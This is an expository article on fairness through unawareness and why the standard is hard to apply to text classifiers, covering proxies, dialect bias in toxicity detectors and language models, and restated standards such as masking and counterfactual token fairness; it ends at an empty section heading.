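# Fairness through unawareness as a standard for text classifiers

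## What fairness through unawareness requires and where it came from

Fairness through unawareness is a standard that counts a decision procedure as fair if it does not explicitly use protected attributes, meaning personal characteristics such as race, sex, religion, disability or age that law or ethics forbids using as a basis for certain decisions. Some authors call it fairness through blindness. Researchers developed it for data in tables, where meeting it can be as easy as leaving out a column. It is harder to apply to text classifiers, which sort written material such as job applications or online comments into categories, because text has no separate column for sex or religion to leave out.

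A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a category, or a score that someone then turns into a category. The categories might be granting or refusing a loan, or removing a comment or leaving it up. Developers rarely write such a function by hand. They gather training data, a set of past cases with recorded outcomes, and adjust the function until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. In the usual notation, each case has a protected attribute $A$, other features $X$ (such as income or postcode) and an outcome $Y$, and $\hat{Y}$ is the classifier's prediction of $Y$.

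### The definition and its loose ends

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines fairness through unawareness in words that later papers still repeat: an algorithm is fair so long as protected attributes are "not explicitly used in the decision-making process". Any function that predicts from the other attributes $X$ and excludes the protected attributes $A$ satisfies this definition. Compliance can therefore be checked from the list of inputs, without examining any decisions. A lender who decides by coin toss complies, as does one whose only rule is to refuse everyone from one neighbourhood.

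The definition's scope depends mostly on the word "explicitly", which it does not explain. A field headed "sex" is explicit. A field headed "maiden name" has a different heading but nearly the same content, and a first-name field falls somewhere between a maiden name and a postcode in how much it reveals about sex. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a catalogue of fairness measures, drops the word and requires the exclusion of all protected attributes from the decision-making process. Taken literally, this might exclude the maiden name as well, although the catalogue acknowledges that compliance does not guarantee an end to discrimination.

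The word "used" leaves open whether the ban on $A$ covers training or only prediction. A developer can consult $A$ while fitting a classifier, for instance to pull the predictions for two groups closer together, and then deploy a classifier that takes only $X$. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, applies the ban at inference, when the finished model makes predictions. The developer complies under that reading, and also under the formal version in Kusner and colleagues, which considers only the finished mapping. The developer does not comply if "used" covers the whole process of building the classifier. Intention can also matter. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reserves "fairness through unawareness" for deliberate omission and treats data that merely happen to lack the attribute as a separate problem.

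Nor does the definition settle which attributes count as protected. Kusner and colleagues take the list as given for any particular problem.

### From civil rights law to data mining

The idea behind fairness through unawareness is older than the software. If the law forbids a lender to decide by race, the obvious engineering response is to keep race out of the lender's data. In *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini list some of the American statutes that computer scientists had in mind, including the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Pay Act.

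American lawyers distinguish two kinds of wrong under such laws. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, whether through an open rule or a hidden motive. Disparate impact means that a rule that is neutral on its face falls much more heavily on one protected group, without adequate justification. British and Australian law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. Unawareness addresses the plainest form of disparate treatment, in which the decision-maker applies a rule about race, but it does not address disparate impact. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) cite the Australian Sex Discrimination Act of 1984, which also covers any "characteristic that appertains generally to persons of the sex" in question, and conclude that deleting the sex column is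 not enough under that act.

Data-mining researchers treated column deletion as the first thing to try and soon found its flaw. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, called it a "naive approach" that fails once someone has other background knowledge. The extended version of their paper, *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, gives an example using credit records with no race field. In these records, 25% of New Yorkers have a bad credit rating, but 95% of people in the neighbourhood numbered 10451 do. Census data add that 80% of the people in that neighbourhood are black. Among 100 residents, then, 95 have a bad rating and 80 are black. Even if all five people with good ratings are black, 75 of the 80 black residents have a bad rating. That is about 94%, at least 3.7 times the citywide rate. The figures are illustrative, but the arithmetic holds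 for any records with those proportions. A classifier trained on such records can learn a rule against the neighbourhood even though its developer has fully met the standard.

Kamiran and Calders's baseline method, "suppression", removes the features that correlate most with the protected attribute as well as the attribute itself. Discrimination can remain after the protected attribute is removed. They called this the "redlining effect", after the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods.

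In 2010, Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer set a different goal, which was to make a classifier's output statistically independent of the protected attribute. In their paper, whose abstract appears in TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020), they modified naive Bayes, a simple kind of classifier, to achieve this. One of their three methods used the attribute directly, training a separate model for each group and then balancing the models against each other. They gave a legal reason for the work, saying that a company that applied machine learning naively would face "huge fines".

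Independence of this kind is an example of group fairness, which means equality of some statistic between protected groups. The statistic may be the selection rate, in which case the requirement goes by the name of statistical parity or demographic parity:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

Group fairness can compare groups by their selection rates, their error rates, or their selection rates among people who deserve selection. Kamiran and Calders illustrate a gap in selection rates with ten job applicants. Four of the five men and two of the five women are selected, so the gap is 40 percentage points. Computing that gap requires knowing each applicant's sex, so group fairness depends on information that the decision-maker must not use under fairness through unawareness.

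### Blindness named, rejected and defended

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) describe an attack on "fairness through blindness" in an appendix of bad practices in *Fairness Through Awareness*. The attack exploits redundant encoding, which means that the protected attribute is also present in other data, so deleting the attribute does not hide it. For example, they argue that deleting the Facebook fields for sex and for "interested in men/women" from a person's online history almost certainly does not conceal that a man is gay. They cite a study that predicted whether men were interested in men from the sexual preferences of their male friends. A classifier fitted to months of browsing data can pick up the encoding without the developer intending it or anyone knowing it exists, which distinguishes redundant encoding from a lender's deliberate use of a postcode to keep out black applicants.

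Their own proposal was a publicly debated measure of how similar two people are for the task at hand, with the requirement that similar people receive similar outcomes. If $d(x,y)$ is the distance between two people and $M$ assigns each person a probability of each outcome, then the difference $D$ between the two sets of probabilities must satisfy

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y).$$

Building such a measure may take human judgement about how people from different groups compare, which requires looking at the groups. Dwork and colleagues did not think equal selection rates were sufficient either. A hostile firm could select the right number of people from a minority but deliberately pick unqualified ones to give the group a bad record. The later *Algorithmic Fairness* partly credits the definition of unawareness to Dwork and colleagues, who had raised it in order to reject it.

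Critics now routinely object that unawareness is ineffective because permitted features can be proxies, meaning they carry information about a protected attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) makes this objection and gives browsing history and the names in a résumé as examples. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, adds a lender who rejects applicants from a particular high school and an employer whose software marks down people who take more paternity leave.

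Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues argued for considering a procedure's inputs in a 2016 workshop paper, *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*. They objected that nearly all work on fair machine learning judged procedures by their results and ignored people's moral sense that some information is unfair to use. They distinguished procedural fairness, which concerns how a decision is made, from outcome fairness, which concerns who ends up with what. Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP*, explain the distinction with software that sorts résumés. Outcome fairness would require the software to accept men and women at the same rate, or make errors about them equally often, whereas procedural fairness would require it to rely on skills and ignore names and pronouns. Balkır and colleagues link procedural fairness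 to disparate treatment and outcome fairness to disparate impact. The procedural requirement in their example is stricter than unawareness, since a first name is not itself a protected attribute.

To measure the moral sense they appealed to, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 100 American crowdworkers whether it was fair to use each of nine features to predict if a criminal defendant would reoffend. 95% said yes for the number of prior offences, 44% for age, 26% for gender and 21% for race. They defined a classifier's process fairness as the share of people who accept all its inputs, so a classifier that uses race cannot score above 21%. Unawareness applies the same idea as a yes-or-no test, with a fixed list of forbidden inputs instead of a poll.

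But the answers changed when the question mentioned consequences. Approval for using race doubled to 42% when people were asked to suppose that it made the estimate more accurate, and fell to 17% when they were asked to suppose that it made black people more likely than white people to get a high-risk rating. The sample was small and, as the researchers say, may not be representative. Still, if judgements about inputs depend this much on results, they are hard to read as a commitment to procedure for its own sake.

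### Why people want it

*Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2021) examines experimentally whether people still support blindness when it does harm. According to the paper, many scholars, engineers and policymakers regard blinding an algorithm to race or gender as a minimal requirement of fair treatment and consider any other practice untenable. Many respondents also preferred blind algorithms, but when blinding put marginalised groups at a disadvantage, respondents no longer treated it as a moral imperative. The effect was of similar size among the general public, computer scientists and lawyers. People seem to value blindness largely because they expect it to protect marginalised groups, which is an empirical claim that can be wrong in a given case.

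Fairness through unawareness has practical attractions. A manager, a regulator and an applicant can all understand the rule that the software never sees anyone's race, and when the data is in a table, an auditor can check compliance in minutes. An organisation can also adopt the rule immediately without demographic data, whereas group fairness requires records of who belongs to which group. Wang and colleagues describe how often these records are missing: European data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin or religious belief, American creditors must lend fairly without collecting applicants' race, religion or sex, and many people prefer not to disclose such information.

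An organisation that doesn't have people's protected attributes has no direct way to find out how its classifier affects different groups. In *Blind Justice*, Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues describe this as a conflict between avoiding disparate treatment, which requires ignoring the attribute, and avoiding disparate impact, which requires examining it, if only to check the finished model. They propose that people supply their attributes in encrypted form, so that the organisation can learn a model that is fair in its outcomes without reading the attributes.

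### How ignoring race can create a disparity

Unawareness may leave existing discrimination in place because of redundant encoding. A stronger objection is that it can create a disparity where none existed, as Kusner and colleagues show with the example of a car insurer.

The insurer wants to predict a driver's accident rate $Y$. Accidents come from aggressive driving, $U$, which the insurer cannot observe. Aggressive drivers also tend to like red cars, so a preference for red, $X$, is a useful clue. Members of one racial group like red cars too, for reasons that have nothing to do with how they drive, and they have no more accidents than anyone else. To put numbers on it, let $A$ be 0 or 1 with equal chance, let $U$ have mean 0 and variance 1 and be independent of $A$, and let

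$$X = A + U, \qquad Y = U.$$

An insurer who follows the standard fits the straight line that best predicts $Y$ from $X$ alone. Its slope is the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $X$. The covariance equals the variance of $U$, which is 1, because $X$ and $Y$ share only $U$. The variance of $X$ is the sum of the variances of $A$ (0.25) and $U$ (1). So the slope is $1/1.25 = 0.8$, and the fitted line is $\hat{Y} = 0.8X - 0.4$. On average $X$ is one unit higher in group 1 than in group 0, so the predicted accident rate is 0.8 higher, although the true average is 0 in both groups. Even though the insurer has never seen the drivers' race, a driver of average carefulness ($U = 0$) gets a prediction of $-0.4$ in group 0 and $0.4$ in group 1.

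If the insurer includes $A$ in the regression, the best fit is $\hat{Y} = X - A$, which equals $U$ and therefore equals $Y$ exactly. The coefficient of $-1$ on race subtracts the part of the colour preference that comes from race and leaves the part that comes from aggression. This removes the gap between the groups, but only by openly treating drivers differently by race, which a defender of equal treatment will see as a drawback. Of two drivers with the same colour preference, $X = 1$, the one in group 0 gets a prediction of 1 and the one in group 1 gets a prediction of 0.

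In this model, a moderate proxy that also predicts the outcome produces a larger gap than a near-perfect proxy for race. If $X = \alpha A + U$, the gap is $\alpha/(1 + \alpha^2/4)$, which is 0.8 for $\alpha = 1$, rises to 1 for $\alpha = 2$ and falls back to 0.8 for $\alpha = 4$. When race almost entirely determines the taste for red cars, colour is a poor predictor of aggression, so the fitted slope shrinks.

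Obeying the standard can therefore create a disparity, but using the protected attribute is not always the cure, as two further cases from Kusner and colleagues show. In the first, a university predicts graduates' success in a society where gender discrimination affects success. With the earlier numbers but $Y = U + 2A$, belonging to group 1 brings an unearned advantage of 2. Regressing on $X$ alone now gives a slope of 1.2 and a gap between groups of the same size. Adding $A$ makes the predictions perfectly accurate but widens the gap to 2, because the regression now reproduces all of the discrimination. In the second case, a city predicts arrests by neighbourhood, segregated housing ties neighbourhood to race, and heavier policing produces more arrests. There too, a predictor with access to race still depends on race after all the legitimate differences have been accounted for. Kusner and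 colleagues judge both cases by their own standard, counterfactual fairness, which requires that a prediction would have been the same had the person belonged to another group.

That makes the advice in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues, 2026) look too broad. The paper recommends that developers first train on the full data set, including protected attributes, because excluding them may damage equity between subgroups. The insurer's case shows that it can, but the university's case shows the opposite. The cases differ in whether the group gap in $Y$ is absent or is itself a product of discrimination. An insurer that doesn't record race cannot tell whether there is a gap in $Y$.

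## Why text has no protected column to delete

The input to a comment filter or a résumé screener is a single string of words, $T = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$, with no separate value for sex or religion. Whether such a classifier uses the protected attribute $A$ depends on how one reads the definition. On a strict reading, $A$ counts only if it is a separate input, so every text classifier complies, including one that has learned to reject any résumé with the word "women's" in it. On a loose reading, $A$ is an input whenever the text reveals it. Most texts by or about people reveal something of this kind, so no classifier that reads the whole text complies.

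An organisation's text may contain personal information that the organisation never collected in a form. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where users describing themselves mention a job title, a university or their native language.

### The author, the person described and the group mentioned

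Each row of a lender's table describes one applicant, so the race column records that applicant's race. A text has an author, may describe someone else, and may mention a group to which neither person belongs. Which of these matters depends on the task, and a remedy for bias involving one can leave bias involving the others in place.

In comment moderation, the problem is often how a classifier treats the group a comment mentions. *NLPGuard* (Greco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examined a toxicity classifier that gave a 0.88 probability of being toxic to the comment "This city is incredibly modern! If you are gay, you are not judged". A developer can respond by replacing "gay" and other identity terms (words that name a protected group) with one neutral token.

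Replacing group names does not help with a sentence like "I saw his ass yesterday", which names no group. In African American English, a variety of English common among African Americans but not limited to them, the sentence is an inoffensive way to say "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, a toxicity detector from Alphabet's unit Jigsaw, scored the first sentence at 95% and the second at 6%.

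In a reference letter, the protected attribute at issue is usually the candidate's. Deleting her name and every "she" hides some of the evidence of her sex but doesn't change the referee's dialect. The same deletion in a comment filter would not stop the filter from reacting to the word "gay". Training a classifier to treat dialects alike would still leave every "she" in the letter. A résumé's author is also the person it describes, so its wording about that person and its dialect are both cues about the applicant. Greco and colleagues mention Amazon's recruitment tool, which learned to downgrade résumés containing the word "women". Deleting that word would have removed one cue without changing the applicant's writing style.

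Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, make similar distinctions for gender and add the person a text addresses. They trained a classifier to recognise the author's gender and tested it on sentences that crowdworkers had rewritten for the test. It averaged 78% on the author's gender but only 47% on the gender of the person discussed, which is no better than guessing between two options. A classifier trained on the gender of the person discussed transferred better, scoring 70% on that task and 68% on the author's gender. The cues for the two tasks appear to overlap, but not enough to treat them as one task.

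There is also evidence that reducing one bias can leave related ones in place. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested several ways of removing bias from a detector trained on tweets. Training only on the tweets that a model found hard or ambiguous reduced false alarms on harmless identity terms. Yet the debiased detectors still flagged some dialects disproportionately, and reducing the bias against dialect did not reduce the tendency to rate Black authors' tweets as more toxic than white authors'.

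The author's group and the group a text mentions can also interact. People may use a reclaimed slur such as "queer" within their own group without offence, while the same word from an outsider may be an attack. Without information about the author, a filter can only estimate which use it is from the rest of the text.

Researchers have studied texts that mention a group more than texts written by its members. Balkır and colleagues explain that it is easier to tell whether a text is about a group than whether a member of that group wrote it. African American English is the main exception, because researchers have a tool for recognising it. Its developers trained the tool by pairing geolocated tweets with US census data on race.

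### What carries the attribute

Identity terms are the closest thing text has to a protected column, but many have more than one meaning. "Black" names a race in "a black applicant" and a colour in "a black desk". Deleting the word everywhere would remove references to race but also damage descriptions of furniture. To remove only the references to race, a person or program has to judge each occurrence in context.

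Pronouns and names reveal sex directly, and names often suggest ethnic origin, religion or age too. Shao and colleagues matched display names against official lists of baby names from England and Wales to assign gender labels to Stack Exchange users who had not stated a gender. But pronouns can mislead. Dinan and colleagues found "steamed", "towed" and "aground" near the top of their list of the words most over-represented in women's biographies on Wikipedia, presumably because some writers call ships "she".

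Other words don't name a group but go with one. "Headscarf" suggests both a religion and a sex, and a degree from a women's college reveals sex about as surely as a pronoun does. Dinan and colleagues measured such associations with the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{gender})}{P(\text{word})}$$

for words that appear at least 500 times. The women's list includes "pregnant", "cooking", "danced" and "emotionally", and the men's includes "finance", "presiding" and "oversee". Some of these words are exactly what a classifier needs. If the task is to sort biographies by occupation, a developer who deletes "finance" because it leans male also deletes the evidence that someone is a banker.

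Some cues exist only in combinations of words. Dinan and colleagues point out that "bag" is a disparaging word for a woman only after "old", and that "cup" hints at a man only after "wear". Deleting words from a fixed list of single words will either miss these cues or remove many uses of "bag" and "cup" that have nothing to do with gender.

Dialect and style carry information about the protected attribute through grammar and spelling. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) examines features of African American English including an uninflected "be" for habitual actions, "finna" for the immediate future, a missing "is" or "are", and "-in" for "-ing". A developer can hardly remove these features by deleting a list of protected words, because the list would have to include words as common as "be".

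Topic is the most diffuse carrier of information about group membership. People from different groups write about somewhat different things, and Hofmann and colleagues note that dialect and topic correlate strongly. Topic can't be deleted because there would be no text left to classify.

### The arithmetic of weak cues

Most of these cues are weak taken singly, but a model can add them up. Suppose someone wants to know whether an author belongs to group 1 or group 0. If the words are independent of one another within each group, Bayes' rule gives

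$$\frac{P(A=1 \mid w_1,\dots,w_n)}{P(A=0 \mid w_1,\dots,w_n)} = \frac{P(A=1)}{P(A=0)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(w_i \mid A=1)}{P(w_i \mid A=0)}.$$

If a word is 1.3 times as likely to come from group 1 as from the other group, seeing it once raises an even chance that the writer is in group 1 to only 57%. Ten such words give odds of $1.3^{10} \approx 13.8$ to 1, or 93%. If a developer finds and deletes three of the ten, the remaining seven still give odds of 6.3 to 1, or 86%.

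The example makes group 1 easy to guess because all ten words point to it. If seven words pointed to group 1 and three pointed equally strongly to group 0, the odds would fall to $1.3^4 \approx 2.9$ to 1, a probability of 74%. The probability also depends on the share of authors in group 1. If only one in ten belongs to it, the original ten words raise the probability from 10% to about 61%.

The result is weaker still when words depend on each other. Someone who writes "goin" will probably also write "feelin", so the second spelling adds little information. If the ten words always came in five pairs, they would count as five cues, giving odds of 3.7 to 1, or 79%. If all ten always appeared together, they would count as one cue, and the guesser would be back at 57%. Because dialect correlates with topic, even cues of different kinds partly repeat each other. Real texts lie between full independence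 and full repetition, but they also contain far more than ten words.

This is redundant encoding again, with the group information spread across so many small cues that deleting any one of them removes little of it. A classifier can be affected without working out the author's group as a separate step. If group and outcome are correlated in the training data, the same cues help to predict the outcome, and training will give them weight.

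### Classifiers that respond to the author's group

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *The Authors Matter* by building the correlation into the training data. One of their experiments used tweets labelled by the author's race and as happy or sad. The training set had equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, and equal numbers by white and black authors. But four in five of the white authors' tweets were happy, and four in five of the black authors' were sad.

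A neural network trained on this set labelled 63% of white authors' test tweets happy, compared with 30% of black authors', although the published error rates imply that half of each group's test tweets were happy. It wrongly labelled 63% of black authors' happy tweets sad, compared with 21% of white authors'. The pattern recurred for gender and age when the task was to detect whether a tweet mentions another user. The answer was yes for 55% of men's tweets and 45% of women's, and for 54% of tweets by people under 35 and 42% of those by older people.

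To find out how the network did it, Liu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the author's group, then estimated which words each network relied on. The more lopsided the training data, the more the two sets of words overlapped. In their illustration, a classifier labeled "Yes, I going to be a great guest!" as positive and the version with "Yup" and "goin" as negative.

Remedies designed for identity terms did not help much. Swapping one group's name for another in the training data was impossible because the tweets contained no such names. Reweighting the training examples, a method developed by other researchers, left the racial gap in happy labels unchanged at 33 percentage points. Liu and colleagues chose the four-to-one skew themselves, so their figures measure what a classifier can learn, not how biased any filter in use is.

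Sap and colleagues found an unplanned skew in hate-speech datasets. In one set of about 25,000 tweets, crowdworkers' "offensive" label had a correlation of 0.42 with the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English. A classifier trained on those labels wrongly flagged 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in that dialect, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. On other tweets, from users who had reported their race in a survey, it was 1.5 times more likely to label African Americans' tweets offensive. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison assumes the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average. The false alarm rates don't need that assumption, but they treat the crowdworkers' skewed labels as correct.

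Sap and colleagues then asked new annotators to rate 1,351 tweets, and told some of them each tweet's likely dialect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of how offensive the African American English tweets could be to anyone fell from 0.55 without this information to 0.44 with it. This complicates the case for fairness through unawareness, because annotators judged the tweets more harshly when they knew less about who wrote them, and a classifier trained on labels from uninformed annotators learns to do the same.

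Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias by dialect in all of them. Annotators' beliefs also matter. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes later work by Sap and others in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. The problem persists in tools still in use. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested a widely used toxicity model called toxic-bert and found that it scored African American English 1.8 times as high as standard American English for toxicity on average, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate".

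Language models, which learn from very large collections of text and can serve as classifiers when asked for a judgement, also show the effect. Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models, up to GPT-4, with a method they call matched guise probing. They gave each model texts in African American English or standard American English, never mentioned race, and compared the model's predictions about the speaker. The texts included 2,019 tweets paired with translations, such as "they be feelin too real" and "they feel too real".

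In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models selected conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they selected death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. Hofmann and colleagues tested other dialects and deliberately noisy text, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain the results.

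When asked about African Americans by name, the same models described them far more favourably, and the two trained with human feedback gave only positive descriptions. Later studies have found less reassuring results. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same kind of probing and found that every model was unfavourable to African Americans when the prompt named race.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model on the same 2,019 pairs. All three are well behind the leading models of late 2026. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. All three favoured standard English even when they rated tweets one at a time, with a moderate gap for how articulate a tweet seemed (0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations of the paired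 differences). The gaps mostly widened when a model saw both versions together, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. Asking a model to rank job applicants is closer to this side-by-side comparison than to rating tweets one at a time.

Naming the dialect somewhat reduced the gaps for Llama and DeepSeek-V3 when tweets were shown one at a time, but increased them for DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model when tweets were compared side by side. Hofmann and colleagues' central result, that dialect alone shifts a model's judgement of the speaker, held for all three models.

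## How the standard can be restated for text

Text has no column for the protected attribute that could be removed, so fairness through unawareness has to be restated for text classifiers. Researchers have proposed at least six versions. Some forbid the classifier to use certain words or limit how much those words can change its output. Others require that nothing the classifier works from reveal the protected attribute. A classifier can meet one version and fail another, so calling it "unaware" means little without naming the version.

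An invented toxicity classifier that reacts to only two words makes the differences easier to see. It starts from −2, adds 3 if a comment contains "gay" and 1.5 if it contains "drag", and converts the total $z$, called the logit, into a probability $p$ that the comment is toxic:

$$z = -2 + 3\,[\text{gay}] + 1.5\,[\text{drag}], \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Each bracket is 1 if its word is present and 0 otherwise. "Some people are gay" has a logit of 1 and scores 0.73. "Some people are straight" has a logit of −2 and scores 0.12. "I perform in drag" has a logit of −0.5 and scores 0.38. Its score stays the same if the developer deletes "gay" and "straight" from every comment.

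### Banning or masking words

Greco and colleagues stay closest to the original definition. Because text has no separate input field for the protected attribute, they require that "words associated with protected characteristics are not utilized in decision-making unless necessary". The exception allows a classifier to use a protected word when the task requires it.

Their framework, NLPGuard, puts this into practice in three steps. The Explainer scores each word's influence on the classifier's output in many sentences, then averages the scores so that rare but influential words also rank highly. The Identifier uses crowdworkers or a language model to label which of the nine characteristics protected by the UK Equality Act 2010, if any, each of the most influential words refers to. The Moderator then alters the training data, for instance by deleting the protected words or replacing them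 with broader terms, and the developer retrains the classifier.

This version lets through any word that the Identifier does not label as protected. It also applies to training, whereas Zhao's reading of unawareness applies to prediction, so the retrained classifier still receives the word "gay" in new comments. The classifier may still react to the word if the developer built it on a language model that had already learned associations with that word.

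Masking closes that gap by hiding the words at prediction as well. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, call it "blindness". They replace every identity term on a list with one neutral token, so the classifier sees that a comment names a group but not which group. If $m(x)$ is the masked version of text $x$, a classifier $f$ meets the requirement when

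$$f(x) = g(m(x))$$

for some function $g$. This is the nearest equivalent to leaving out a column. Kusner and colleagues' definition admits any function of the unprotected features, and masking admits any function of the masked text. An auditor can check it by reading the code that prepares the input.

The neutral token can acquire its own weight. Suppose retraining gives it a weight of 2 in the toy classifier. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" then both score 0.50, while "Some people are tall" scores 0.12. Similarly, Garg and colleagues' masked classifier gave both the "gay" and the "straight" sentence 0.61.

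Masking also leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. Garg and colleagues give the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple". With both group names masked, "church" and "temple" still distinguish the two.

### Requiring the same output after a swap

Another approach lets the classifier read the words but requires it to treat them alike. Garg and colleagues call this counterfactual token fairness. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a list of identity terms. For two terms $a$ and $a'$ on the list, $\Phi_{a,a'}(x)$ is the text $x$ with every $a$ changed to $a'$ and every $a'$ to $a$. The set $\Phi(x)$ collects the results for all pairs of terms on the list. The classifier passes if

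$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every text } x \text{ and every } x' \in \Phi(x),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tolerance that the developer chooses. The toy classifier's scores for "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" differ by 0.61, so it fails at any tolerance below that.

In their experiments, Garg and colleagues report the average difference over many texts, which is a weaker test than the definition. If 99 texts show no difference and one shows a difference of 0.9, the average is only 0.009, but the classifier fails the definition at a tolerance of 0.05. A text that contains no listed term also can't violate the definition, because $\Phi(x)$ is then empty, so a classifier that penalizes African American English can still pass perfectly.

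Masking guarantees counterfactual token fairness with $\epsilon = 0$ for single words on the list, because a text and its swapped version become identical once masked. But a classifier can also meet this standard while using those words. If the toy classifier gave "straight" the same weight of 3 as "gay", both sentences would score 0.73 and the classifier would pass with $\epsilon = 0$, even though it relied heavily on both words. Counterfactual token fairness forbids treating one group's name differently from another's, but allows the score to depend on whether a group is mentioned.

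Garg and colleagues point out that the restated standard is also independent of equal error rates. Suppose that comments mention one group only when discussing marriage law and another only when discussing sport. A classifier could judge every real comment correctly, and so have equal error rates for both groups, yet give very different scores to swapped comments that nobody has posted. Some pairs should get different scores, such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", and Garg and colleagues allow developers to leave such pairs out of $\Phi(x)$.

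*Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) extends the requirement to several words at once. "She is going to church" has three counterfactuals, which change "she" to "he", "church" to "temple", or both. A text with $k$ sensitive words and one replacement for each has $2^k - 1$ counterfactuals. To limit the number, Lohia combines changes only within a clause. "She is going to church, a white guy will be there too" has two sensitive words in each of its two clauses, so it yields six counterfactuals instead of fifteen.

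The extended requirement includes all the single swaps, so it is at least as strict as the original for the same list and tolerance. Masking can guarantee it too, but only if the list includes words such as "church" and "temple".

Lohia counts a failure when at least one counterfactual changes the predicted label, and uses no tolerance. With a cut-off of 0.5, a drop in score from 0.98 to 0.52 passes, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 fails. An optional step also replaces words that explain the prediction with their opposites, even when they have nothing to do with protected attributes, so that "He is a polite white man" becomes "She is a rude black woman". The new sentence keeps the old label for retraining, which in a toxicity task would teach the classifier to ignore rudeness.

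### Swaps that produce impossible texts

Changing one word can produce a sentence that hardly anyone would write. Lohia's examples include a statue of Vishnu in a church and a statue of Christ in a temple. Changing only "He" in "He and his friends" gives "She and his friends", which doesn't describe the same situation with the sexes reversed.

Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, analyse the logic of this problem for tables. They write unawareness as a formula about pairs of cases. If $x_N$ stands for the unprotected features of case $x$, and $\kappa$ is the classifier, then for all $x$ and $y$

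$$x_N = y_N \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(x) = \kappa(y).$$

Under the standard, two cases with the same unprotected features must get the same decision. Proving a decision unfair requires a witness, which is a second case that differs only in its protected features and gets a different decision.

In one of their examples, the law allows only women to take three months of parental leave. Suppose an employer refuses a bonus to every woman. To show that her sex decided her case, a woman who has taken the leave would need as her witness a man who took the same leave and got the bonus. No such man can exist, so she cannot prove the decision unfair by this method, although the employer's rule considers nothing but sex.

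A reference letter might contain the sentence "She returned from maternity leave in May". If an auditor changes "She" to "He", the new sentence is unlike almost anything in the training data. A text classifier will still return a score, but if the score changes, that might be because the sentence is odd. If the score stays the same, that might be only because "maternity" had already revealed the candidate's sex.

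Ignoring constraints between features can also make a fair rule look unfair. For example, a bonus rule might pay employees who are male and met their goals, or female and met their goals. Every employee in the example is male or female, so the rule depends only on goals. But an auditor who changes "male" from 1 to 0 and leaves "female" at 0 creates an employee of neither sex, who gets no bonus.

Repairing the standard by comparing only possible cases can leave it with nothing to test. Cooper and Bousdira construct a classifier with three yes-or-no features, $a$, $b$ and $c$, of which only $a$ is protected. In every possible case, $a$ is true if and only if exactly one of $b$ and $c$ is true. The classifier outputs $a$, yet it passes because $b$ and $c$ together determine $a$, so no two possible cases differ in $a$ alone. This is an extreme case of redundant encoding. A letter that reveals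 the candidate's sex through a name, several pronouns and a women's college comes close to it, since no natural letter differs from it in just one of those words.

Cooper and Bousdira propose judging decisions by their explanations instead. An explanation is a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the decision in every possible case that has those values. They discard any explanation that a strictly more general one covers. A decision is fair if at least one remaining explanation contains no protected feature. The only explanation for refusing the woman a bonus is that she is female, so the decision is unfair even without a witness.

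They prove that this test and the pairwise formula agree about every classifier when no constraint links protected features to unprotected ones. Text rarely meets that condition. The test is also hard to carry out, as they acknowledge. It needs strict constraints written down in advance, but most links between words are only tendencies.

### Limiting the influence of protected words

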